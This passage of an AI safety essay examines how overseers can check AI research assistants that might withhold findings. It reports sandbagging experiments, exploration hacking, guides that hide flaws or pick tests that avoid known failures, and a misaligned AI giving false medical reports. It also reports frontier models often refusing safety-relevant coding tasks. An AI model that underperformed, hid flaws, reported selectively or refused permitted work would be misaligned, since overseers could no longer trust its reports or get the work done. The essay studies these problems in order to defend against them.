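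The commenter preferred to keep the model close to what people would do. People would take over partway through the model's answers and continue them. A second model would learn to imitate these continuations, and training would penalise the first model for departing from the imitator. The penalty is the KL divergence, which is the average, over the model's choices, of the logarithm of how many times more likely the model is than the imitator to make each choice. If people would use the package 5 per cent of the time and the model always uses it, the penalty is ln(1/0.05), or about 3, per component, and it falls to about 1.4 if people would use the package 25 per cent of the time.

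This method discourages choices that would be odd for a person, and it doesn't push a harmless model towards harmful answers. But it could limit the model to human ability, and it needs continuing skilled human work. The authors' side didn't want to depend on human ability or human work for AI systems that do AI research, though it agreed that an experiment comparing the two methods would be valuable.

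The discussion also produced a test that would give the authors' side fair confidence in the game. Researchers would first train a model to imitate code with security flaws, then train it on the game. The rate of flawed code should return to normal after a number of training steps roughly proportional to the number of flawed examples. AISI's research agenda *Evaluation and Guarantees in Reinforcement Learning* lists tests of such methods among the questions with no earlier work known to AISI.

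### Answers that never reach the checker

Hilton and colleagues' main example is a model that gives sound advice about experiments but never mentions what the researchers have overlooked. The commenter classed this as sandbagging, or underperforming on purpose, because anyone who could recognise the gap would rate advice that mentioned it more highly. The reply was that some problems are hard to explain to a person, and some harms build up over several steps that nobody reviews together.

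A checker can reject false results, but it can't find a true one that the guide never proposed. A complete search would eventually find it, and for some kinds of search the delay is bounded. A search with a fixed budget may stop before then and report that it found nothing.

Suppose there is a 50 per cent chance that a program has a serious flaw, and a search with an honest guide would find the flaw 80 per cent of the time. If the search finds nothing, the chance of a flaw falls to 17 per cent. But if there is a 25 per cent chance that the guide would hide any flaw it found, the chance of a flaw falls only to 29 per cent.

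A guide can also miss things because it searches badly. In *Failing to Explore*, JafariRaviz, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) asked models to find the highest point of a hidden curve with 48 queries. The curve had seven low hills and one narrow peak at least four times as high. A few lines of code reached 97 per cent of the maximum on average by using 80 per cent of the queries on random points and the rest near the best point so far. GPT-5, set to minimal reasoning, reached 72 per cent. Models tended to settle on a low hill early and search around it with their remaining queries. This weakness may fade as models improve. *Re-Search* (2026) examined 1,200 games in which models asked yes-or-no questions, and found that weaker models searched too narrowly or too widely, while stronger ones were more balanced.

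Deliberate underperformance is harder to deal with. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), one team trained two models to underperform on certain tests and three to behave suspiciously without underperforming. A second team, which had to tell them apart, classified one of the five correctly at first, and two once it could train the models itself. Training on a single correct demonstration restored full performance in both underperforming models, but it sometimes improved the others too, so an improvement didn't prove that a model had been underperforming deliberately. This training also requires a correct answer to demonstrate, which nobody has when the task is to find an unknown flaw.

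Models can also hold back during training. In *Exploration Hacking*, Jang, Falck and colleagues (2026) trained models to avoid trying the actions that training would have reinforced. These models resisted attempts to bring out particular abilities but still performed normally on related tasks. *Propensities Please* (2026) taught a model that high scores on dangerous-capability tests would count against it. When the researchers then presented ordinary data-analysis questions as such a test, the model underperformed on 96 per cent of them, up from 43 per cent before it was taught this.

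These experiments made models underperform or gave them a reason to, so they don't show how often models do so in ordinary use. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) looked for sabotage by four frontier models working as coding assistants on safety research, and confirmed no instances. They report that two of the models, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and an early version of Opus 4.5, often refused safety-relevant tasks. Refusals also leave gaps in the research, but people can see those gaps.

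Debate can fail if a debater keeps quiet about a flaw, so *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025) lists a solution to this problem among its key assumptions.

### A minimum standard

When a guide withholds good answers because it prefers others, the user can limit the loss by announcing in advance the lowest quality they will accept. *Delegated Search Approximates Efficient Search* (Kleinberg and Kleinberg, 2018) models an agent that examines n candidates and shows the user one. With a well-chosen minimum, the user gets on average at least half the value they would get by examining all n candidates themselves, however much the agent's preferences differ from theirs.

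Suppose there are ten candidates, with quality spread evenly between 0 and 1. The best has an average quality of 0.91. If the user sets the minimum at 0.8, the chance that at least one candidate qualifies is

1 − 0.8¹⁰ ≈ 0.89

so the user gets at least 0.8 × 0.89, or about 0.71, even if the agent always shows the worst candidate that qualifies.

The rule works only if the user knows how many candidates the agent examines and how their quality varies, and can measure the quality of the proposed one. The agent must also prefer having a proposal accepted to proposing nothing. The rule therefore can't restrain a model that gains from hiding a flaw, or one whose answers contain harm the user can't see.

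### A true report on the wrong questions

A guide may also select what to investigate. Suppose there are 100 ways an AI system could fail, it actually fails in ten of them, and there is time to test only 20. Testing 20 at random would expose at least one failure about 90 per cent of the time. A guide that can predict the failures could avoid them by choosing all 20 tests from the other 90. Its report that the system passed every test would be true, and repeating the tests would confirm it.

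This can happen without any intent to mislead. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) argues that when AI agents research whether the next AI system is safe, the overall assessment can be badly wrong even if no individual piece of evidence is. Suppose ten studies suggest that a system is safe, and each has a 10 per cent chance of being misleading. If the errors are independent, the chance that all ten mislead is one in 10 billion. If all ten rest on the same theory of how models behave, and that theory has a 10 per cent chance of being wrong, the chance that all ten mislead is 10 per cent.

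If an agent picked a few key papers, people could combine them more easily, but they would have to trust the agent's choice. Bowkis and colleagues propose research on instead having an agent condense a large body of work into a few new studies. Its score would depend on how well another agent could use the new studies to predict the conclusions of the original work. This would penalise an agent for leaving out important results, though it couldn't reveal questions that nobody had studied.

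### Searching beyond the guide's suggestions

People can reserve part of the budget for tests that the guide doesn't choose. If they choose five of the 20 tests at random, they have a 42 per cent chance of finding at least one of the ten failures. With ten random tests, the chance is 67 per cent. If there were only one failure, random tests would probably miss it, as spot checks of a proof would. People also need a list of possible failures to draw from, and if the guide wrote the list, it could have left some out.

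Using several guides helps if they miss different things. Two guides that each miss 20 per cent of flaws would together miss 4 per cent if their errors were independent, but 20 per cent if they had the same blind spots. Bowkis and colleagues warn that AI agents often share weights, training data and training methods. But even copies of one model can help with ordinary search mistakes. JafariRaviz and colleagues had GPT-5 search a tree for hidden rewards. Splitting 48 queries among four separate runs and keeping the best result raised its score from 0.63 to 0.94. A single run could have made the same queries, so the gain came from not committing to one branch.

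Competition between guides with different goals gives mixed results. *Delegating to Multiple Agents* (Hajiaghayi, Rezaei and Shin, 2023) takes the model in which an agent shows a user one candidate and adds more agents. If each agent knows what the others have found, the one with the best candidate has to offer something at least as good for the user as the runner-up's best. If the agents don't know this, in some cases they all propose their worst candidates and none can expect to gain by changing.

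To test whether models are withholding arguments in a game such as debate, AISI suggests training one player further while keeping its opponent fixed. If the fixed player's results hardly get worse, this is some evidence that the models weren't holding back.

Another safeguard is to limit how much the guide can influence. *Friend or Foe* (Fudenberg and Liang, 2025) describes a case in which 40 per cent of patients have a certain trait, and exactly those patients need treatment. A misaligned AI reports that none of them need it and that two-thirds of the other patients do. The doctors can check only the overall rate, which is still 40 per cent, so they treat only patients who don't need it. Fudenberg and Liang recommend giving the AI information that separates out only a small group. If 25 per cent of patients need treatment and the trait picks out 1 per cent, a false report can lead doctors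 to treat at most that 1 per cent wrongly, but an honest AI can also help only that 1 per cent.

Developers can also keep the guide from choosing the questions. In an August 2026 project by Anthropic, AI models acting as researchers chose methods for correcting faults such as overconfidence in other models, but the results were scored on fixed benchmarks. The AI researchers tried to raise scores on three to five benchmarks per fault, and other benchmarks were held back to test whether the improvement was real.

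A report can also state what the search left out. JafariRaviz and colleagues had a small model search for the highest point, and periodically replaced its record of the search with a summary that listed every point tried and highlighted the gaps between them. With six summaries, the model's score rose from 0.33 to 0.62. A short program can find the gaps on a line because the line's endpoints are known. But nobody has a complete list of the ways an AI system could fail, so a safety report can name only the gaps that someone has thought of.
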